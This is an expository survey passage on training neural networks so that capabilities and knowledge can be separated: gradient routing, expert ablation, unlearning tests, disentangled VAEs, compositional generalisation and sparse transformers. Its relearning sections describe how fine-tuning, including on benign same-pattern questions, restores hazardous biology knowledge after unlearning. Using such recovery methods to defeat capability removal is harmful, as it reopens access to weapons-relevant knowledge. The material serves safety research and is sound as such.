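# Training neural networks so that their capabilities and knowledge are separable by construction

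## What separation means and how it is tested

In separation by construction, the developer decides, before or during training, which part of a neural network will hold a given skill or body of knowledge. Ordinary training adjusts the whole network towards correct outputs, and skills form wherever they help produce those outputs. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the training signal, which depends on the network's inputs and outputs but not on the mechanism between them.

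Some researchers hope that a network with separate parts will show compositional generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on new combinations of elements that it met one at a time in training. Others work on safety and want to switch off one capability, such as virology that could help a weapons programme, while everything else keeps working. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "separate", and a network can pass one test of separation and fail another.

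### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers that training can change are called parameters, or weights, and large language models have billions of them. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss is the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

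The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single pass from the output back to the input. An optimiser then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. Any example can therefore change any parameter that took part in the prediction, whatever else that parameter does.

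Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks with two layers each. The attention layer has several heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of hidden units, or neurons, suppresses most of the negative values and compresses the result again. Heads and neurons are convenient units for separation because a developer can set some of them to zero without changing the others. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block of a 254-million-parameter model for the knowledge they wanted to remove.

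A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. For a token with vector $x$, the router gives every expert a score, keeps the $K$ highest and discards the rest. The layer's output is

$$y=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the list of scores, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is a weight that depends on that expert's score. The model of Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so that about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters work on any one token. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty, which spreads the tokens evenly over the experts.

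A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is divided into experts, but nothing in its usual training makes each expert specialize in one subject. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in an ordinary MoE, the groups were prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

### Why ordinary training entangles

Two capabilities are entangled when they depend on the same parameters or features, so that changing one changes the other. Some entanglement comes from the subject matter. As Cloud and colleagues note, biological knowledge includes much of what a person would need to build a biological weapon, and however a network stores this knowledge, removing the part needed for weapons also removes some of its knowledge of biology.

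The rest arises because shared features save capacity and nothing in the loss rewards separate storage. Cloud and colleagues mention that an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) trained on only half of the handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9, also reconstructs the other half with low error, presumably because the same strokes and loops serve both. Separate stroke detectors for each half would take twice as many neurons without lowering the loss.

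Networks may also pack unrelated features into the same space. This is called superposition when a representation has more features than dimensions or, loosely, more features than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference, but this does little harm when features are rare because they seldom occur together. Since the five features share two dimensions, a developer can't delete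 one of them by deleting a dimension.

How far this carries over to large models remains open. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that features at right angles to one another produce the same mixed neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. The difference matters for separation because a change of coordinates would separate rotated features but not overlapping ones. Overlap may even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference between features that tend to occur together can reinforce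 the signal, so a method that forces them apart could lose that benefit.

### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Researchers use "separation" to describe three different properties. In a disentangled representation, each internal variable tracks only one underlying factor of the data. In a functionally modular network, each module has one function. A module is a designated part of the network (neurons, attention heads, an expert or an adapter) that a developer can switch off or replace as a unit. Localised knowledge is stored only in known parameters.

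A hypothetical network that reads handwritten digits shows how much these differ. The digit and the slant of the handwriting vary from image to image, and the network must report both.

- Suppose the reader compresses each image into two variables, one for the digit and one for the slant. The code is perfectly disentangled. Yet the same early layers may compute both variables, in which case there is no module to remove and no known place where the shape of a 7 is stored.
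- Suppose instead that one module names the digit and another measures the slant. Each has a single function. But the slant module has to know that a 7 has a sloping stroke anyway, or it would report every 7 as slanted, so knowledge of 7s sits in both modules. Inside either module, every neuron may respond to a mixture of digit and slant.
- Suppose, finally, that everything specific to the digits 5–9 sits in one marked block of weights. Deleting the block removes it. The block still does two jobs, naming and measuring, and its neurons may mix the two factors as freely as before.

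None of the three properties implies another, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for another. A developer who wants to withhold virology needs the model's knowledge of it to be localised. A tidy representation is of little use for this if the weights that produce it are shared with other subjects.

Developers can produce these properties in three ways, and many methods combine two of them. They can put a penalty or bottleneck on the representation to discourage it from using many variables at once. They can choose an architecture that limits which parts work together, such as an MoE, whose router activates only a few experts at a time. Or they can control which data updates which parameters, as gradient routing does by masking gradients according to the training example.

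### The baselines

The forget set is the data whose knowledge a developer wants to be able to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model must maintain its performance. Data filtering leaves the forget set out of training, so the model cannot learn from it. For this reason, researchers usually treat filtering as the standard for removal. Filtering requires accurate labels and a new training run for every capability profile (the set of capabilities left on in one deployed version). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on five profiles, and filtering required five runs.

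Post-hoc unlearning changes a trained model's parameters until the model stops showing the targeted knowledge. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that text to be forgotten produces scrambled activations at a chosen layer, while activations on text to be retained stay close to what they were. This takes far less compute than a new training run, but it changes parameters that the rest of the model depends on.

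A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of weights trained on top of a frozen model. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W+BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072. As a baseline for separation, the developer trains the base model on filtered data and then trains one adapter per capability, so that withholding an adapter withholds its capability. This is a serious alternative to more elaborate methods, although Roland and colleagues caution that adapters may be too small to absorb a capability at the scale of pretraining.

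### Four tests

Ablation deletes a module, or sets its parameters or output to zero, and compares the loss before and after. If the capability is separable, the loss should rise a lot on the forget set and almost not at all on the retain set. Removing any large piece of a network might do harm, so the test needs a control. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) deleted the experts that they had designated for hazardous biology from an MoE model. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a four-way multiple-choice test of such knowledge, fell from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of other experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%, so the larger drop was due to which experts were deleted, not how many.

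Loss can also overstate how much knowledge ablation removes, because ablation sometimes raises the loss enormously just by pushing the probability of a few relevant tokens almost to zero. Shilov and colleagues therefore fit a small correction to the model's output scores before their main comparisons of forget and retain loss. Even with this correction, an ablation test measures only how the network behaves immediately after the damage.

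The isolation test keeps some modules, discards the rest and checks whether a capability survives. Wang and colleagues kept 32 of the 128 experts in each layer, chosen for one subject at a time. Their model lost about one percentage point of accuracy, while a standard MoE lost more than ten. The 32 experts are evidently enough for the subject, but the test doesn't show whether the other 96 could also handle it, which is what matters to anyone who wants to remove a capability.

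A relearning test fine-tunes the model on forget data after removal and tracks how quickly the capability returns. The following loss figures are invented.

| Model | Retain loss | Forget loss | Forget loss after fine-tuning on 1 million forget tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Full model with its module ablated | 2.52 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| Model trained on filtered data | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

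The module does very well on the ablation test, but the knowledge was probably in the other layers all along. Deleting the module raises the forget loss by 1.00 and the retain loss by only 0.02. After a million tokens of fine-tuning, however, the ablated model recovers 0.90 of that 1.00, while the filtered model improves by only 0.15 with the same fine-tuning. The ablated model is very unlikely to have learned the subject from scratch so much faster than a model of the same kind that never saw it. More likely, the module held some late step needed to express the knowledge, and fine-tuning quickly rebuilt that step. Even before fine-tuning, the ablated model's forget loss of 3.40 (middle column) was worse than the filtered model's, so part of that loss must come from disruption rather than missing knowledge.

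This reading depends on having the filtered model as a baseline. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that relearning time alone is not a reliable measure, since nobody knows how many steps a model that never learned the material would need. Shilov and colleagues provided a baseline for biology, using models trained on Wikipedia. A model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed fine-tuning on 13 million forget tokens to return to the unfiltered model's loss, while a model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects needed 92 million, roughly two thirds of all the biology text in the corpus.

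Deeb and Roger also found a way to distinguish recovering knowledge from re-teaching it. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth, which it could not infer from the rest. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on the held-out fifth returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning with every unlearning method they tried, so those facts had been hidden in the weights rather than removed.

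Unlearning can be undone without training on forget data. Jin and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available MoE model, and WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science portions removed, and accuracy rose to 78.3%. On another model, Gemma 4, accuracy recovered less fully, from 29.2% to 60.8%, compared with 78.9% originally. They were comparing RMU with their own method, though they did tune RMU with a hyperparameter search.

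*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers some evidence on why this happens. It reports that unlearning methods mostly alter the dominant directions of a model's internal representation, and that retraining reverses these changes most easily. The form of the fine-tuning text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless questions with the same sentence pattern as the forgotten ones but different names can bring the forgotten answers back, while text about the same entities in another format does not.

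Passing a relearning test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model whose general abilities are badly damaged also relearns slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some of 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model looked resistant only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Every relearning result should therefore include the retain loss. It should also include the relearning budget, since recovery can depend on how much data and compute the attacker has. Roland and colleagues use about half a million tokens to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect that even a filtered model would partly recover with much more data or compute.

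Recombination, the last of the four tests, checks whether each capability still works when several modules are switched on together or a changed module is put back. Modules that do well alone can fail this test. Roland and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter for each of four specialist domains. When they added all four to the base model at once, it performed worse in every category than with the virology adapter alone. In a small trial, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 32 experts separately and returned them to the full model, which improved but did not match the 32 experts on their own.

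A good result on recombination shows that modules can be combined without interfering with one another. It does not show that any of them can be removed cleanly, because a model that stored a capability in two places would do just as well on the test. It also does not establish compositional generalisation. A model that combines a virology module and a programming module may answer questions in each field well but still fail at a task that needs both, such as writing software to analyse viral genomes.

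## Training latent variables to stand for independent factors

Pictures of a single object can vary in the object's shape, colour, size and position. A network that kept each of these factors in a separate variable might be able to recognise or draw a purple cube after seeing purple things and cubes, but never a purple cube. This ability is called compositional generalisation. The variables are latent, meaning that the training data does not list them and the network has to infer them from the pixels. Representations that separate the factors in this way are called disentangled, and in the late 2010s many researchers tried to produce them by changing the loss of variational autoencoders. They expected disentanglement to lead to compositional generalisation, but it mostly did not.

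### The beta-VAE objective

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a short list of latents $z$, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from $z$. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE in 2017. Its training maximises, on average over the images,

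$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, $q(z|x)$, is from a fixed prior $p(z)$. The prior is usually a set of independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$, and the beta-VAE uses a larger value.

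For one latent, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. It is zero if the encoder gives mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, but then the latent carries no information. An informative latent needs a small standard deviation and a mean that changes with the image. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the divergence is about 3.8. Using the latent this way raises the objective only if it improves the log-probability of the image by more than 3.8 at $\beta=1$, or by more than 15.2 at $\beta=4$.

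A larger $\beta$ therefore makes some latents noisier and leaves others with no information, starting with those that contribute least to reconstructing the pixels. Reconstructions lose detail because the decoder can't recover the information missing from the latents. In effect, $\beta$ controls the bandwidth of the bottleneck, as Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) put it in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*.

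The link with independent factors is clearer once the average divergence is split into three parts:

$$I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The first part is the information the code holds about the image. The second part, the total correlation, is zero only if the latents are statistically independent of one another across the data set. The third part keeps each latent's overall distribution close to the prior. The beta-VAE multiplies all three by $\beta$, so it discards information as it pushes the latents towards independence. Two variants from 2018, beta-TCVAE and FactorVAE, put the extra weight on the total correlation alone.

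### Scoring a code

A developer who knows the true factors can score how well a code separates them. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more the most informative latent reveals about it than the second most informative does, as a share of the factor's entropy. Suppose shape takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If one latent carries 1.8 bits about shape and the second carries 0.2, the gap is $(1.8-0.2)/2=0.8$. If the second carries 1.7 bits, the gap is only 0.05, although the code reveals shape just as well. The MIG is the average gap over all factors.

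The score does not penalise a latent for storing several factors. If one latent stored both shape and colour in full and the others stored nothing, the gap would be a perfect 1 for both factors. Another metric, Modularity, detects this by checking whether each latent depends on at most one factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the metrics in use differ systematically and do not always agree on what counts as disentangled, so a claim that a code is disentangled means little without the name of the metric.

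### Why data alone cannot pick out the factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) used a theorem and a very large experiment to show that the whole programme depended on assumptions that few papers had stated.

A case with two factors contains the whole argument. Let $z_1$ be the position of an object and $z_2$ its size, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

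$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but a change in size alone now changes both of them. If a decoder draws the right image from $z$, adding a step in front that turns $u$ back into $z$ gives a decoder that produces the same images from $u$, with the same frequencies. A learner trained only on images therefore has no basis for preferring $z$ to $u$, however many images it is given. Any method that recovers position and size when those are the true factors would give an entangled code if $u_1$ and $u_2$ were the true ones.

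Normal distributions make this easy because they look the same after a rotation, but the theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a density. Uniformly distributed factors, for example, can each be converted to a normal distribution, rotated together, and converted back. Locatello and colleagues prove that there are always infinitely many such transformations in which every new variable depends on every old one. Statisticians had known a similar result for nonlinear independent component analysis since 1999.

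The theorem leaves open the possibility that unsupervised disentanglement works on real images, but only with inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the data. Existing methods might already have had such biases, so Locatello and colleagues tested six of them, including beta-VAE, beta-TCVAE and FactorVAE. They trained each method on seven data sets of simple images, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 models. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latents.

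The choice of method explained an average of 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, less than tuning and chance combined. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a poor penalty strength often beat runs with a good one because they had a better seed.

Developers could not recognise the good runs without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and the other scores that need no labels showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Tuning settings on one labelled data set and reusing them on another worked little better. These settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and metric, but in only 59.3% on a different data set and 54.9% when the metric changed as well.

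Part of the problem was that most of the penalties acted on random draws from the encoder, whereas researchers generally use the means as the representation. Stronger penalties made the draws less correlated, but they made the means more correlated in every method except one, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled, so codes learned with supervision might do better.

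### What restores identifiability

Factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents. Locatello and colleagues recommended giving up the purely unsupervised setting and named grouped examples, temporal structure and interaction with the environment as promising sources of extra information. Such information would rule out the rotated code for position and size, for example.

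- **Paired examples.** Show the network two images in which the object has the same position and a different size. In the true code one latent differs between them, and in the rotated code both do. A penalty on the number of latents that differ within a pair then favours the true code.
- **Labels.** Some images with known position and size settle the matter directly, since neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ matches either label.
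- **An auxiliary variable.** Suppose each image carries a time stamp, and from noon onwards positions vary more, with variance 4 instead of 1. Position and size remain independent. But the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is half the difference between the two variances, so it rises from 0 in the morning to 1.5 in the afternoon. Only the true code stays independent all day.
- **Assumptions about the generator.** If the data is a linear mixture of the factors, the trick of stretching and squeezing is no longer available. Rotating two independent uniform variables turns a square of possible values into a diamond, and the coordinates of a point in a diamond are not independent. This is why linear independent component analysis can recover non-Gaussian factors, as Comon proved in 1994.

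Each of these methods requires knowing which images form a pair, what the factors are, or how the images were produced. A collection of unlabelled images does not contain this information.

### Tests on held-out combinations

Montero and colleagues tested whether a disentangled code helps a model handle new combinations of factors in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) and *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). In the first paper, they left selected combinations out of training, in splits of varying difficulty, and checked whether VAE-based models could reconstruct images of the missing ones. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises both papers as finding that a model's ability to compose new combinations was largely independent of how disentangled its code was.

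Xu and colleagues asked instead how easily a simple model could predict the factors from the code. They used dSprites, a set of more than 180,000 drawings of simple shapes that vary in five factors, and MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of an object on a robot arm that vary in seven factors. They trained on a random tenth of the factor combinations and tested on the rest. They first trained beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE models on the training images without labels, then froze them and fitted linear models to predict each factor. In the main comparison, they fitted the linear models on 500 labelled examples.

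On dSprites, raising $\beta$ made predictions on the unseen combinations worse, and in most cases the best value was zero, which removes the penalty. Disentanglement scores rose with $\beta$, but MIG and three other metrics showed no positive correlation with generalisation. The layers just before or after the bottleneck often gave better predictions than the latents themselves, even though the method is meant to improve the latents.

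Xu and colleagues got better results with a different bottleneck, in which the encoder outputs a message of about ten discrete symbols and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. Features computed from the message generalised well, especially when there were few labels. Widening the bottleneck generally helped here too, whether through longer messages or larger vocabularies.

In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that the problem was representing each factor with a single number. They changed three methods to use a vector for each latent instead of a single number, and changed a fourth, which already used vectors, to use single numbers. They followed Xu and colleagues' test, with the same one-to-nine split and 500 labels. The table gives their results on Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms with six factors. DCI measures disentanglement, accuracy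 is for factors treated as categories, and $R^2$ is for factors treated as quantities. The last two columns are for unseen combinations.

| Method | DCI, number → vector | Accuracy, number → vector | $R^2$, number → vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.88 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.45 → 0.87 |
| SAE (separation through the decoder's structure) | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.72 → 0.95 |
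| VCT (a transformer with one token per concept) | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.91 |

Generalisation improved in every row. Disentanglement improved in only one, and for beta-TCVAE it halved while accuracy doubled. The pattern was similar on MPI3D. Extra capacity explains these results better than extra separation does, and a plain autoencoder with no disentangling penalty also generalised better as its bottleneck grew. The disentangling methods had lower accuracy than that autoencoder but higher $R^2$. Among runs of a single vector-based method with different seeds, the better-disentangled ones had higher accuracy, though not higher $R^2$, so separation may still help once the code is wide enough.

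In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues took the true factor values as an ideal code and multiplied them by a random invertible matrix, so that every variable became a mixture of all the factors. DCI fell from 0.99 to 0.18, but accuracy on new combinations was 1.00 and $R^2$ was 0.99. A linear model can undo a linear mixture, so it gains nothing from having each factor on its own axis. When they instead kept each factor on its own axis but rescaled the code differently for training and test images, DCI stayed at 0.99 while accuracy fell to 0.75 and $R^2$ to 0.46. Generalizing to new combinations depends on each factor being encoded the same way whatever other factors it appears with, which the usual metrics do not measure.

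Disentangled codes had failed to help with later tasks for at least two reasons. The penalty removed information that those tasks needed, and the scores were higher for codes with aligned axes, which the tasks did not require. Neither reason applies to a code that is perfectly separated and complete, so whether such a code would be enough remains an open question.

### How a decoder undoes the separation

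Liang and colleagues removed the encoder and supplied the perfect code directly. Their network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, in separate input units and must draw a blurred spot (a two-dimensional Gaussian bump) at that position in a grayscale image of $N\times N$ pixels, with $N=28$ in the standard set-up. The training positions form a square ring around an empty centre, so training includes every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ but not the combinations in the centre.

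The network failed in the centre. It drew several spots instead of one, typically copies of training spots that shared either the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. This happened with four ways of encoding the coordinates, and fully connected decoders behaved much like convolutional ones. For a new pair of coordinates the output was approximately

$$D(x,y)\approx D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y),$$

where $D$ is the decoder, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the coordinate encodings averaged over the training set. The decoder had memorised its training images and, for a new input, added together those that matched in one coordinate *or* the other. Drawing a single spot requires a place that matches in one coordinate *and* the other. On the training positions the two rules give the same images, so the loss did not distinguish between them.

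To find where the separation broke down, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activity changes when $x$ or $y$ moves slightly. If $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are the squared lengths of these two changes and $g_{xy}$ is their dot product, the factorisation score is

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}.$$

The score equals 1 if the two changes are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. It declined from layer to layer, and the representation became distorted, especially over the empty centre. The proposed explanation is that the layers have to bend a complete square of coordinates into a set of images with a hole in it, which mixes the coordinates.

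That explanation is less certain than the description of the failure. The score declined only gradually. In a second experiment, a network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it blended the images at the two edges of the gap, although its internal representation stayed smooth. Memorising and blending can evidently occur without much distortion.

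Two changes made composition work. First, Liang and colleagues changed the architecture to give each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ its own $N\times N$ matrix, laid out like the image, and later layers combined these matrices. The network still failed at unseen positions. They then wrote each matrix as a sum of row-times-column patterns and added two penalties to the loss. A penalty on the entropy of the patterns' weights pushes the network to use only a few patterns, so that the matrix has low rank. A penalty on the variance within each row or column vector discourages matrices that depend on isolated entries.

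With both penalties, the matrix for a given $x$ became a stripe across the image at that coordinate, and likewise for $y$. The network could then place a spot where two stripes crossed, even when the region missing from training was a corner, which required extrapolating beyond the training positions. The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly. The variance penalty alone helped a great deal with new positions but worsened the drawings at familiar ones. Combining the two gave the lowest error on new positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

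The other change was to the data and needed no special architecture. Liang and colleagues added $2N$ images that each showed a single stripe, one for every value of $x$ and one for every value of $y$. A network trained on stripes alone drew both stripes for a new pair of coordinates, so it had learned to add the factors but not to intersect them. Adding a small number of spots, all outside the missing region, taught it to intersect them. The number of examples needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly with $N^3$ for spots alone and with $N$ for stripes and spots together. Doubling the width of the image therefore multiplied the number needed by about eight for spots alone and by about two for the combination.

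In both cases the network represents each factor separately in the output space, which the paper calls forced rendering. The idea is easy to apply here because a spot is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe. For most data, nobody knows what the equivalent of the stripes would be. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is a toy one and do not claim that the approach applies everywhere.

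An earlier experiment on language gave a similar result. In *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Zheng and Lapata (2021) trained a small transformer on sequences that contained two relations, such as the "on" and "in" of "the cake on the table in a house". In training, the network saw all ten first relations on their own, but only one of them combined with the ten second relations. The other 90 combinations were kept for testing. A network trained to identify only the second relation was right every time. When the same network had to identify both, its accuracy on the second relation fell to about 55%, because it had to use one internal vector for both predictions. Marking in the input which words were relevant to each prediction brought accuracy back to 97% for the second relation and 100% for the first.

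Because real sentences do not come with such marks, Zheng and Lapata had their full model encode the input again before producing each output symbol, so that each encoding could specialise. They report better generalisation on two benchmarks for translating sentences into formal queries and on one for machine translation. The method takes more computation because the encoder has to run once per output symbol. Keeping the relations separate during the computation helped here, and a disentangled code at one layer does not guarantee that separation.

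### Diverse data without a disentangling objective

Large vision models now learn from hundreds of millions of images without a disentangling penalty. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether data alone is enough for a model to handle new combinations of familiar properties. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, to identify two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and varied the number of values per property and the share of combinations in the training set. With three values per property and six of the nine combinations in training, accuracy was near 100% on those six. On the other three, it dropped sharply for at least one property in every data set, by around 78% for coloured handwritten digits.

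With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60–80% lower. But the test was nearly impossible to pass because each colour appeared with only one shape, which creates a supervised form of the identifiability problem. If every red object is a square, the labels "red" and "square" always occur together, and a model cannot learn from any number of these images which label refers to the colour.

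Uselis and colleagues found better evidence by varying the diversity of the data. With the size of the data set fixed, the network generalised better when they added more values per property or more combinations of the same values. When the network saw fewer than 10% of the combinations, its features did not distinguish the properties well. When it saw about 25% to 75%, a linear classifier trained on every combination could identify both properties perfectly from its features, but the network itself reached only 60–80% accuracy on unseen combinations. Above 75%, its accuracy exceeded 90% on most data sets.

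At that stage the features had become linearly factored, which means that the vector for an image is approximately the sum of one vector per property. In such a code,

$$f(\text{red circle})=f(\text{red square})+f(\text{blue circle})-f(\text{blue square}),$$

so the position of an unseen combination follows from those of familiar ones. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the structure is exact and the property vectors are linearly independent, a classifier needs only two combinations per value to handle all the others. A linearly factored code need not be disentangled in the beta-VAE sense. Mixing the axes with an invertible matrix leaves a sum of vectors a sum of vectors, which is why the scrambled code in Yang and colleagues' control still generalised perfectly.

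The drawback is that this required very diverse data. Covering three quarters of all combinations may be feasible for two properties, but each additional property multiplies the number of combinations, and web-scale data covers very few of them. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most noun-adjective pairs never occur. Large pretrained models still did better than networks trained from scratch. Features from CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and from DINOv2, which learns from images alone, were partly linearly factored. With only two combinations per value, the best model for each data set identified at least one property with more than 90% accuracy, though no model did so for every property.

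A year later, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) asked what must be true of a representation that does generalise. They consider a frozen encoder with linear classifiers trained on its output by gradient descent. After training on any permitted subset of combinations of property values, the classifiers must get every combination right, and they must assign the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they saw. For properties with two values each, they prove that the encoder's output must then be a sum of one vector per property, and that the direction in which one property varies must be at right angles to the direction for any other. The result holds even for some small permitted subsets, such as well-chosen sets of five from the 16 combinations of four such properties.

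The theorem applies only if retraining leaves the probabilities unchanged, a condition that Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. It would not apply to a model that names every combination correctly but becomes more or less confident after retraining. The right angles seem unnecessary for accuracy alone, since a random invertible matrix generally destroys them and yet did no harm in the 2023 control. In CLIP, DINO and SigLIP models, Uselis and colleagues find partly additive codes with nearly orthogonal directions, and models with more of this structure generalise better to unseen combinations. This is a correlation, and diverse training data could produce both the structure and the better generalisation.

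Compositional generalisation may therefore require factorised codes, but in a weaker sense than the beta-VAE was designed to achieve. Under the theorem's assumptions, each property needs its own direction in the final representation, but not its own variable. The theorem implies nothing about the weights that compute the property.

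## Training sparse or readable units

Some researchers try to separate a language model's computation by constraining its weights or individual units during training so that each carries one meaning. Most interpretability research instead starts from a finished model, often by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations (the values its units take on a given text) as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that explanations built on these features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's own mechanisms. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, hoping to read the remaining ones directly.

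### Holding most weights at zero

Each token in a transformer has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Its entries are the residual channels. In an ordinary, dense model, every neuron connects to every channel, so the network can spread one concept over hundreds of them. With sparse weights, each neuron has only a few connections and can't read a concept spread that widely, which encourages the network to keep each concept in a few channels and use few neurons for it.

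Gao and colleagues start training with all the weights of a GPT-2-style model in use. After each optimiser step, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks during the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Every weight still receives a gradient, so a weight at zero can return if a step makes it larger in absolute value than one currently in use. They restrict activations less, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and all were trained only on Python code.

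### Cutting out the circuit for a task

To find out which parts of the network do what, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes one residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

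The search leaves the weights alone and trains one extra number, $\tau_i$, for each node. A node stays in the circuit if its number is positive. Otherwise the search freezes the node's activation at its average over the training data. The quantity to minimise is

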